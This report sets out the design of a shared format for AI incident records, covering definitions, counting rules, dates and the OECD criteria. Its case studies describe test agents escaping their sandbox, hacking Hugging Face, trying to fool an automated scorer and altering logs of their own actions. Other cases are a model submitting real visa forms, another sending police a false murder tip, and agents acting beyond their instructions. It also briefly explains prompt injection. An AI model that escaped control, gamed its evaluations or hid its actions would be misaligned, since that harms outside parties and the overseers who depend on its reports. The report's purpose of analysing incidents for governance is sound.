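# Designing a Common Format for AI Incident Records

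## What an incident record is and what a shared format does

An AI incident record is a structured description of one event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Companies keep records about their own products, regulators collect them under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and volunteers compile public ones from news reports. Reading many records together lets someone count failures, notice a fault that recurs in different products, or warn others who run the same software. This depends on a common format, with the same fields and consistently defined terms. AI has no such format in general use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the number of fields ranged from 7 to 53.

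In an invented example, a customer in Toronto asks a shop's AI assistant to order two water filters for her refrigerator. The assistant orders twelve filters of a type that does not fit and charges $212 to her card. The shop built the assistant on a model it rents from an AI developer, so the customer, the shop and the developer each end up with an account of the event.

| | Developer's record | Shop's record | Customer's complaint |
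|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 March, 02:15 UTC | 6 March | 3 March |
| System | Model name and version | "Shopping assistant 3.2" | "Your chatbot" |
| Event | Purchase call completed without user confirmation | Wrong item, refunded | "It bought things I never asked for" |
| Loss | No such field | Refund of $212 | $212 |
| Identifier | Session number | Order number | None |

Every entry in the three records is accurate, but nobody holding all three could tell that they describe one event. The dates differ because the developer's clock runs on UTC, where it was already the next day, and the shop dated its record from the refund request. A database that included all three would count three incidents, and a regulator who searched for the model by name would find only one of the records.

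A very similar incident happened in February 2025. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler wrote in The Washington Post that he had asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought the eggs, for $31.43 with delivery. The case is *Incident 1028* in the public AI Incident Database, whose editors entered four things in the field for implicated AI systems: Operator (a product), Instacart (a grocery delivery service), GPT-4 (a model) and "AI agent systems" (a general category). OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so the company apparently knew of other occasions. The public entry is based on one newspaper article, and readers can't connect it to any records OpenAI has of those other occasions.

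### Model, scaffold, tool and agent

Part of the confusion in that field comes from how these products are built. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text or images and returns an output. It cannot buy anything on its own. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies instructions and memory and runs the model in a loop. In each cycle, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. A *tool* is an outside function that the model can call through the scaffold, such as a product search or a payment system. An *agent* is the model, scaffold and tools working together on a task over several steps.

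Suppose two shops build agents on the same model. The first shop's scaffold waits for the customer to press a button before every payment, but its search tool reads from last month's catalogue, so customers approve goods that are out of stock. The second shop has a current catalogue but no approval button, and its agent buys twelve filters. A record that gives only the model's name would group these failures together, even though they have different causes. Such a group would be large, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families.

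*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues from first principles that an agent would behave like its bare model only if inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all stayed similar, and that a scaffold immediately changes the scale and complexity of the inputs. The paper describes its case as preliminary. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much scaffolds matter by running six models through four sets of safety test questions, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scoring 60,112 answers. A scaffold that makes the model alternate between reasoning and acting and one that divides the work among several agents each lowered the average score by 0.8 percentage points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

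The averages hide opposite changes in individual models. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Some of the shift comes from the test format, because Gringras found that the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options, so most of the model calls received an open question. These are test scores and not accidents, but nobody could have predicted them from the scaffold alone or the model alone, so an incident record has to identify the combination.

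AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. A person may use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, a programming interface, or another company's product such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the 12 reporting systems have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to free text, if they collect them at all.

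### Four layers

People who call for "a standard" for AI incidents can mean any of four things.

The *schema* lists the fields, their types and allowed values, and which fields are required. For the water filters, a schema could require every date to include a time zone and state which event it dates. The *controlled vocabulary* is a fixed set of codes for a field. The developer and the shop would both have to pick from the same list, perhaps choosing "purchase outside the user's instructions", instead of the developer writing "call completed without user confirmation" and the shop writing "wrong item". The *exchange format* is the machine-readable form used to share the record. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, produces files in JSON-LD, a text format that can link each field name to a published definition.

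The *reporting regime* is the set of rules on who must report what, to whom and by when. A legislature could change the deadlines in these rules without changing any field in the incident record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares two examples. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's law SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

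The draft international standard ISO/IEC 25870, a list of data elements for AI incident reports, has the same limit on its scope. Its project editor, Michael Garris, presented it as a working draft at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. According to his *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the standard does not cover how to design or operate a reporting system, who should own it, what makes an incident reportable, who is responsible for reporting it, or who should receive the report. A country could adopt all the data elements and still decide those matters for itself.

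Whoever writes the schema has to know roughly what reporting rules will require, even though others set those requirements. If a law has one deadline for a death and another for a power cut, the schema needs a harm field precise enough to tell them apart. If a law lets a company report early and fill in the cause later, as the European Commission's approach does, the schema also needs a way to mark a record as provisional.

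### Parsing a record and understanding it

Two systems have *syntactic interoperability* when the receiver can open the sender's file and read each value into the right field. They have *semantic interoperability* when the receiver also understands the record as the sender did. SEMIC's *Introduction to interoperability*, a handbook for European public administrations, describes this second condition as "what is sent is what is understood" and gives the example of a field tagged "bank". Any program can read the tag, but neither the program nor a person can tell from it what sort of bank the field contains. The handbook recommends linking the tag to a definition in a shared vocabulary, where a bank is a type of organisation with a board of directors and a headquarters.

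The three dates in the water-filter case would fail in this way. Each is valid, so the software would raise no error, and an analyst would conclude that the shop's assistant had misbehaved on three separate days.

A written definition helps, though it may not be enough. A paper from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gives the example of two people who both accept that "an aircraft is a vehicle that moves through the air". In one person's work, every aircraft has a fixed wing and an engine, while the other's work includes balloons and helicopters. They agree on the definition but will still misread each other's data. People could easily interpret "AI agent" or "loss of control" just as differently, which is a reason to include worked examples in a vocabulary.

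People in health informatics have struggled with this for longer, and they distinguish four levels of interoperability. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* uses a hospital and a child-welfare system as its example. At the foundational level, one can receive data from the other. At the structural level, they share file types. At the semantic level, both define a given blood test the same way. At the organisational level, they have agreed policies on sharing, consent and privacy. Much of what this report calls the regime belongs to the organisational level, and two bodies with perfectly matched files may exchange nothing until they agree on those policies.

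### The number of translators

The standard argument for a common format is that it requires fewer translators when many organisations exchange records. If *n* organisations each have their own format and exchange records with all the others, each format needs a translator into the other *n* − 1 formats, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1) one-way translators. With a common format, each organisation needs one translator into it and one out of it, for a total of 2*n*.

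Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work for software designers, compares the number of translators needed with and without a common format. For two formats, a common format is wasteful because it requires four translators instead of two. For three formats, both approaches require six. For six formats, translating directly between each pair requires 30 translators, while using a common format requires 12. The same formulas give 56 and 16 for eight formats, and 132 and 24 for the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed.

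The figures somewhat overstate the advantage of a common format. They are based on everyone exchanging records with everyone, whereas many incident records travel one way, from a company to an authority. They also leave out the work of maintaining a translator after it is built. Pfaff, Champion and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) as a Meta Model*, polled a group of medical research sites and found that maintaining one shared data model took on average just over one full-time post a year.

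Translating records into a common format can lose information. Pfaff and colleagues converted hospital data into FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. Their hospital had 44 codes for how a patient's stay ended and FHIR had 11, so some distinctions were lost. When a local code had no equivalent, as was generally true of "Other", they left the field blank. Some of this loss was a choice. To keep the data uniform, the team declined to create custom code sets, although FHIR allows users to add their own extensions. A common format makes such losses worse in one respect, because a record passing between organisations is translated twice. If the common format has 11 codes, two hospitals that use the same 44 can no longer tell each other which one they meant.

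The amount of information lost in translation depends heavily on how well the formats match. *A National, Semantic-Driven, Three-Pillar Strategy to Enable Health Data Secondary Usage Interoperability*, on Swiss research data, reports that mappings between data models are often partial because the models represent information in incompatible ways. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* reports converting most of a large set of patient records to a common model with very little information loss. The number of translators needed is therefore a good argument for having a common format, but it doesn't help determine how detailed that format should be.

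### What the records are for

How much detail an incident record needs depends on its use. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences in what current forms collect about an AI system to a lack of agreement on what incident reports are supposed to do. The reports can serve at least four purposes.

*Counting* requires only a few fields, but every record must have them: a date, a place, a code for the harm, and an identifier that exposes duplicates. For the filters, the harm code could be "Financial loss, under $1,000." Counting also requires even coverage. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data points that analysts could not compare. Public AI databases contain only what someone published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for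 AI Agents* (2025) points out, so a rising count may partly reflect rising press interest.

*Warning others* has to happen quickly. Another shop that uses the same model needs the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the fault and any known fix. It doesn't need to know about the customer's $212. People who receive such reports told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has made the fault public or is about to. Of the 12 systems, only those of Google and CERT, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, collect this information.

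*Finding causes* requires the most information. Someone investigating the filter order would want the activity log, with the customer's exact words and every tool call. They would also want to know what permissions the shop had given the agent and who decided that purchases needed no confirmation. Most of this information is held by the developer and the deploying company, often in separate pieces, and never reaches a public database.

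When the purpose is *enforcing the law*, the fields follow the wording of the statute: the legally responsible company, the category of harm, and perhaps the date the company found out. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even without harm, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A schema built only around injuries and losses would have no field for such an event.

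These purposes can also pull against each other, and regimes have to choose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and sorted the choices under seven heads:

- the policy goal, which is either learning about safety or holding someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
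- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security
- how far the risk has to have gone, from a mere hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing or penalising

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. US aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary scheme. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. The design is hard to apply elsewhere.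 When the railways copied it, 23 of about 800 companies joined. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from NIST's workshop, similarly separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notification of an authority.

The choice of who reports matters just as much for the filters. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. The customer in Toronto would most likely write to the shop, so a regime that collected reports only from model developers would never receive her account. The developer's record also has no field for her loss.

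Several reporting regimes will probably apply to the same event. Wei and Heim note that in US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and that the resulting data are hard to combine. A shared format would leave these requirements in place, but a company could describe an incident once and send each agency the fields its rules call for.

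## What counts as one incident

A company that wants to use the same incident record for every agency that asks must first determine whether it has had an incident and, if so, how many. Official definitions differ on which events qualify, and most don't specify whether a fault that recurs a thousand times belongs in one record or a thousand.

### Definitions that start from harm

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI *incident* as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. The harm can be injury or damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It can also be a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights.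 A *hazard* is an event or circumstance of the same sort that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

The OECD's wording, which *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) also uses to tell incidents from risks, is broad. "Development" includes tests before release, and "indirectly" covers harm caused when a doctor follows a system's bad advice. But the harm must have already happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody, that counts as a hazard, in the same class as a known weakness that has never caused trouble.

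The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples of near harm is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the OECD would class as a hazard rather than an incident. Because the event need only be alleged, editors can open a record from a newspaper story before anyone has proved it happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that AIAAIC, another public collection, covers an event only if it "becomes public", which would exclude any failure that a company keeps to itself.

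The draft standard ISO/IEC 25870 largely merges the OECD's two classes. Garris gives its definition as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. With a single class, the reporter doesn't have to choose between two. But "can" sets no minimum likelihood of harm. Almost any malfunction can result in harm under some circumstances, so two companies that both apply the definition honestly could send in very different numbers of records.

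"Associated with" is also a looser link than "leads to", which may be an advantage. Paeth and colleagues point out that to establish cause, an investigator has to know what would have happened without the AI system, which is often impossible.

The EU's AI Act sets the narrowest of these tests. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. The European Commission has said that serious incidents with general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that this guidance isn't binding.

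### Control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) gives a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian network protection), published it as voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents.

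A *control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These are the limits the operator set to define the task or to maintain human oversight. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts whether or not anyone outside the company notices or is harmed.

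"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies give the example of a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. They treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident, because the source of a control incident is an AI system, whereas the target of a cybersecurity incident is an information system. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm without permission may have caused a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

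The words "implicit" and "significant" in the definition call for judgement. When the shopping assistant bought twelve water filters instead of two, it probably broke no written rule, but the shop surely expected it to buy what customers asked for. That expectation could count as an implicit policy. It is harder to say whether a $212 mistake is "significant", and the agencies list a severity score among the areas for future work.

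The agencies also define a *control near miss* as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The ISO draft instead uses "near miss" for an event that came close to causing harm. If an agent gets past its operator's restrictions but does no damage, the agencies would count a control incident, while someone using the ISO draft might call the same event a near miss. A record with a box marked "near miss" would therefore be ambiguous unless it also had a field for what nearly happened.

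Even within the US government, the scope varies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the White House's task force on advanced AI is looking at incidents in general, including jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its restrictions. The key practices focus on agents that overstep their limits on their own. When the European standards body ETSI drafted its own specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), it found a similar split between people working on "AI safety" and people working on "AI security", who needed different information.

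### Four hard cases

The following cases are invented, though the third resembles a real scandal in the Netherlands. The answers follow each definition's wording, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

| Case | OECD | ISO draft | EU serious incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection.** Hidden text on a web page makes a shopping agent send a customer's address to a stranger. | Incident, as a violation of privacy rights | Incident | Possibly, if it breaches EU data protection law | No: an attacker directed it |
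| **Harmless crossing.** During a test, an agent opens files that its operator had closed to it, and changes nothing. | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Incident, if harm was possible | No | Yes, if the action was significant |
| **Biased decisions.** A benefits system wrongly accuses thousands of families of fraud, most of them from minorities. | Incident | Incident | Yes, if it breaches obligations on fundamental rights | No: the system stayed within its limits |
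| **Refusal.** A health chatbot won't discuss a user's chest pain, and the user delays calling an ambulance. | Incident, if the delay made the illness worse | Incident | Only if death or serious harm to health followed | No: the chatbot overstepped nothing |

No case has the same result in all four columns. The definition of a control incident covers only the case in which nobody suffered, so a complete database of control incidents and a complete database of harms could share almost no records.

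The prompt injection is not clearly excluded, because the agencies' footnote concerns only the *primary* cause. Suppose the attacker plants text requesting the customer's address, and the agent also sends her payment details. An investigator would have to decide how much of this the attacker directed. The record could at least have separate fields for whether an attacker intervened and what the agent did beyond the attacker's instructions.

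The biased system's harm may be invisible in any single case, because each family sees only its own letter. Paeth and colleagues describe harms that are spread over thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them. Their example is Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed. A schema that requires a named or counted victim would exclude such a case, but dropping the requirement will let in records that are hard to compare with the record of a car crash.

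The refusal is the easiest incident to miss because the activity log shows only the chatbot politely declining a request and the conversation ending, as it would for a correct refusal. The harm happens later and elsewhere, so only the user or a hospital could report it. A schema that records what the system did by using a list of actions might also have no code for failing to act.

No single definition of "incident" can determine which records every recipient accepts, so it seems better for the record to hold the facts that the definitions depend on. These include whether harm occurred or only could have, what kind of harm it was, whether anyone directed the action, whose limits the system crossed, and whether the system was being tested or in use. Each recipient could then apply its own definition. A yes-or-no field for "incident" would record only one answer and leave out the reasons for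 it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving many agents practice problems in an isolated environment. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability. Some agents escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this on 21 July and said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had never meant to release.

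The extent of the breach is fairly well established. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI found that they had used accounts on four other online services. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

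The explanation of why the agents went to Hugging Face has changed. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents went there for the solutions to the test. In August METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers by illegitimate means, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A record completed in July would have contained a motive that the investigators later rejected. A format therefore has to let the reporter revise an entry and show readers that it has changed.

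Under the key practices, this would almost certainly be a control incident, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only inside the test. It was also a cybersecurity incident with Hugging Face as the target. It meets the ISO draft's definition, and it meets the OECD's if intrusion and copying private code count as harm to property.

California officials nevertheless said that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Their view is understandable given the statute's short list of "critical safety incidents." Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another entry covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths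 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The breach had no known consequences of these kinds.

The remaining entry, on deception, doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The agents' behavior comes closer to meeting this one, because METR and Redwood found that they had worked to alter the logs of their own actions. But the entry excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, and it is debatable whether that includes deceiving the scorer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met California's definition. Laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

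LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November and blamed the company's lack of safeguards. An event can evidently be serious enough for a state to sue over even if the state's reporting law doesn't cover it.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, since the breach caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

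Some lawyers also argue that, regardless of harm, the Act does not cover testing at all because it exempts research, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a related doubt about the unreleased prototype, which did most of the work in the breach. The AI Office nevertheless found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more.

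The uncertainty already affects what gets reported. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before companies have to report it. A count of formal notifications to the AI Office would therefore partly reflect how companies interpret the law.

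### One record or many

The Hugging Face breach can be counted as one incident, because it arose from one evaluation. It can also be counted as six, with a record for each affected organisation (Hugging Face, the four other services and OpenAI), or as 700, with a record for each agent. None of the official definitions settles which count to use. The phrase "series of events" in the OECD definition allows one record to cover many events but doesn't require it, and the same is true of "one or more" agents in the definition of a control incident.

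The editors of the AI Incident Database met the problem early because they had to process the reports by hand. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three kinds of entry:

- An *incident* is an alleged harm or near harm event in which an AI system is implicated.
- An *issue* is an alleged harm by an AI system that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.
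- A *variant* is an incident with the same causes as a known incident, similar harms and the same AI systems.

Their worked example is facial recognition at Israeli military checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about the technology, but none described a known case of it misidentifying a Palestinian, so the reports remained in a queue. Classified as an issue, they could enter the database at once. The first known misidentification would then become an incident, and later ones would be variants, which editors could add without researching each from scratch. Paeth and colleagues later announced that they would align "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

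Each variant gets its own identifier, which names the issuing body, the incident and the variant. If another customer reported that Operator had bought groceries without being asked, for the same reason as in Incident 1028, that report might become AIID:1028.1. Including the issuing body lets several countries run databases without giving two events the same identifier.

The choice of counting rule can change a trend line substantially. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested on a practice copy of a US visa form had found the real form on a government website and submitted it. It did so once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The table counts these submissions under four rules, along with two events from July, the Hugging Face breach and a false tip that another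 Anthropic model sent to the police.

| Counting rule | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event, in the month it happened | 1 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats as variants, in the month of the first event | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every event, in the month of disclosure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Repeats as variants, in the month of disclosure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

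August has by far the most incidents under the first rule and none under the second. Under the third, incidents peak in October, when Anthropic had already found the problem. The total is 22 or 3, depending on the rule. We can't infer how often AI fails from these few events at two companies, but a government that saw only one of the four lines could easily draw the wrong lesson.

A database can leave the choice of rule open. If every variant has its own date and a link to the first incident, an analyst can apply any of the four rules to the same records. If the reporter instead writes "20 visa applications, May to August" in a text box, analysts can't see the August peak. Sometimes there are too many events to list. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000 would give 1,000 such answers in 100 million conversations, and no one would record each one separately.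 In such cases, a count for each month would preserve most of the information.

The phrase "same intelligent systems" is a weak point in the definition of a variant. McGregor and colleagues don't say how much a system can change and still count as the same. If Anthropic updated the model or its scaffold between May and August, it's unclear whether the August applications were variants or a new incident. For a product updated every few weeks, the amount of change allowed could decide most cases.

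The AI Incident Database's totals depend on how its editors group reports into incidents. In 2022 it held more than 300 incidents, compiled from more than 2,000 reports. By 2024 it held over 750, from more than 3,000 reports. The number of incidents had grown by roughly 150% and the number of reports by roughly 50%. The press may have covered each event less, or the editors may have grouped reports differently, and the totals alone don't show which. Entries also differ greatly in size, though each adds one to the total. Several crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have their own entries, while Incident 711 covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes.

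Mixing kinds of event makes this worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, combines public incident records, lawsuits, and companies' reports of misuse they had stopped. It finds that AI use is growing substantially faster than the number of incidents, a result that holds under many different assumptions. But it describes the resulting index as very noisy, partly because the index doesn't separate near misses from actual harm. A field for whether harm had occurred, which is also needed for the hard cases, would have made that separation possible.

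### Which date

The last two rows of the visa table differ from the first two only in the date they use. The false police tip shows how far apart the dates of one event can be.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled it in, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, opening or using accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The case is a good test of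 the words "implicit policies" in the key practices, because no rule forbade submitting the form but nobody at Anthropic wanted a model to invent evidence in a murder case.

The police department said the tip had been flagged as spam and never reached an investigator. It called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected the submission only in late September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October. Hoefer describes at least three different clocks in the episode.

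| | Philadelphia tip | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July | Main attack from 8 July, peak 11–13 July |
| Detection by the developer | Late September | 19–20 July |
| Developer notifies the affected party | 7 October | By 21 July |
| Public disclosure | 9 October | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, and most of that time passed before it knew that anything had happened. If it made the discovery on 25 September, for instance, it told the police 12 days later. That would comply with a 15-day limit that runs from discovery, as California's does, even though the police had a false tip in their system for almost three months. Delays can also come after discovery. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after it discovered that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, Fischer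 and Presta write. A record with only one date, or only the total delay, would not distinguish the Philadelphia delay, which was mostly a failure of monitoring, from the Australian one, which was a decision about reporting.

The breach of Hugging Face shows why a record needs to include who detected an incident as well as when. Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July. If each company filed a record with a single "date detected", the dates would differ by several days, though both would be correct.

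The date of occurrence can be the hardest to establish. The Hugging Face incident could be dated from 8 July, when the main attack began, or from late May, when a team at OpenAI saw that models under test were reaching the open internet. Paeth and colleagues describe a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use or, since many of the children went into foster care, when the harm ended. A date field that accepts only a single day would force an editor to invent one. The field has to accept a range, a month or "unknown", and if a source gives only "late September", the editor should record that without making it more precise.

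## The formats proposed for AI incidents

The OECD's reporting framework makes the incident's date, the country and the name of the AI system optional. Two later standards projects started from this framework, and all three have many fields for the harm and its setting but few for how the system was built. Regulators' own forms follow the wording of particular laws. The European form handles dates and provisional findings much better, but it also has no field for an agent's scaffold or tools.

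### The OECD's 29 criteria

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe a form meant for anyone to fill in, whether a regulator, a company or a member of the public. They wanted countries to agree on it before setting up reporting schemes, because aligning finished schemes would be expensive.

The OECD's staff drew on four resources: the organisation's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which collects incidents from the news. These have 168 criteria in total by the paper's count, so the staff must have merged or dropped almost half to reach the 88 candidates they considered. They chose 29, of which ten appear in at least three of the four resources. The paper calls these ten the "minimum common denominator". The staff added the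 other 19, the "complementary" criteria, because they thought the information essential.

| Dimension | Candidates | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **88** | **29** |

The staff kept 6 of the 30 candidates on data, model, task and output (20%) and 23 of the other 58 (40%). The three-out-of-four rule probably explains some of the difference. The recall portal covers products of every kind and is unlikely to have fields specific to AI, so an AI criterion would have had to appear in all three of the other resources. A field for an agent's tools was unlikely to do so, because the classification framework dates from early 2022, before companies were selling agents built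 on language models. The staff could still have added such a field as a complementary criterion, but they didn't.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. The customer whose AI assistant ordered the wrong water filters could complete all of them.

| Mandatory field | The customer's entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI assistant bought the wrong filters |
| Description | I asked for two filters and it bought twelve that don't fit |
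| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter information | User of the system, with an email address |
| Supporting material | Order confirmation |
| Severity | Incident |
| Harm type | Economic/property |

This record would meet the requirements without a date, a country, or the names of the assistant and the shop. The OECD's rules guarantee only the harm code among the four fields needed for counting incidents (date, place, harm code and identifier). Country, sector and affected stakeholders are all optional, although Perset and colleagues give them as examples of the criteria most common in existing systems.

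The 29 criteria include no identifier. AIM gives each entry a number, so the OECD may have expected the receiving database to assign one. That would not help with the filters, because the customer, the shop and the developer could each get a different number from a different database. The paper expressly allows countries to make more of the fields mandatory, but a country that wanted an identifier would have to create one itself.

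### What the OECD list leaves out about the system

By subject, 13 of the 29 criteria concern the harm and its setting, such as the date, the country, the industry, the people affected and any violation of rights. Eight concern the report itself, the system's relation to the incident and the response. The remaining eight concern the AI system, though four of these describe it from the outside: the organisation that developed or deployed it, the licence, the task and the level of autonomy. (Someone else might place one or two of the criteria differently.)

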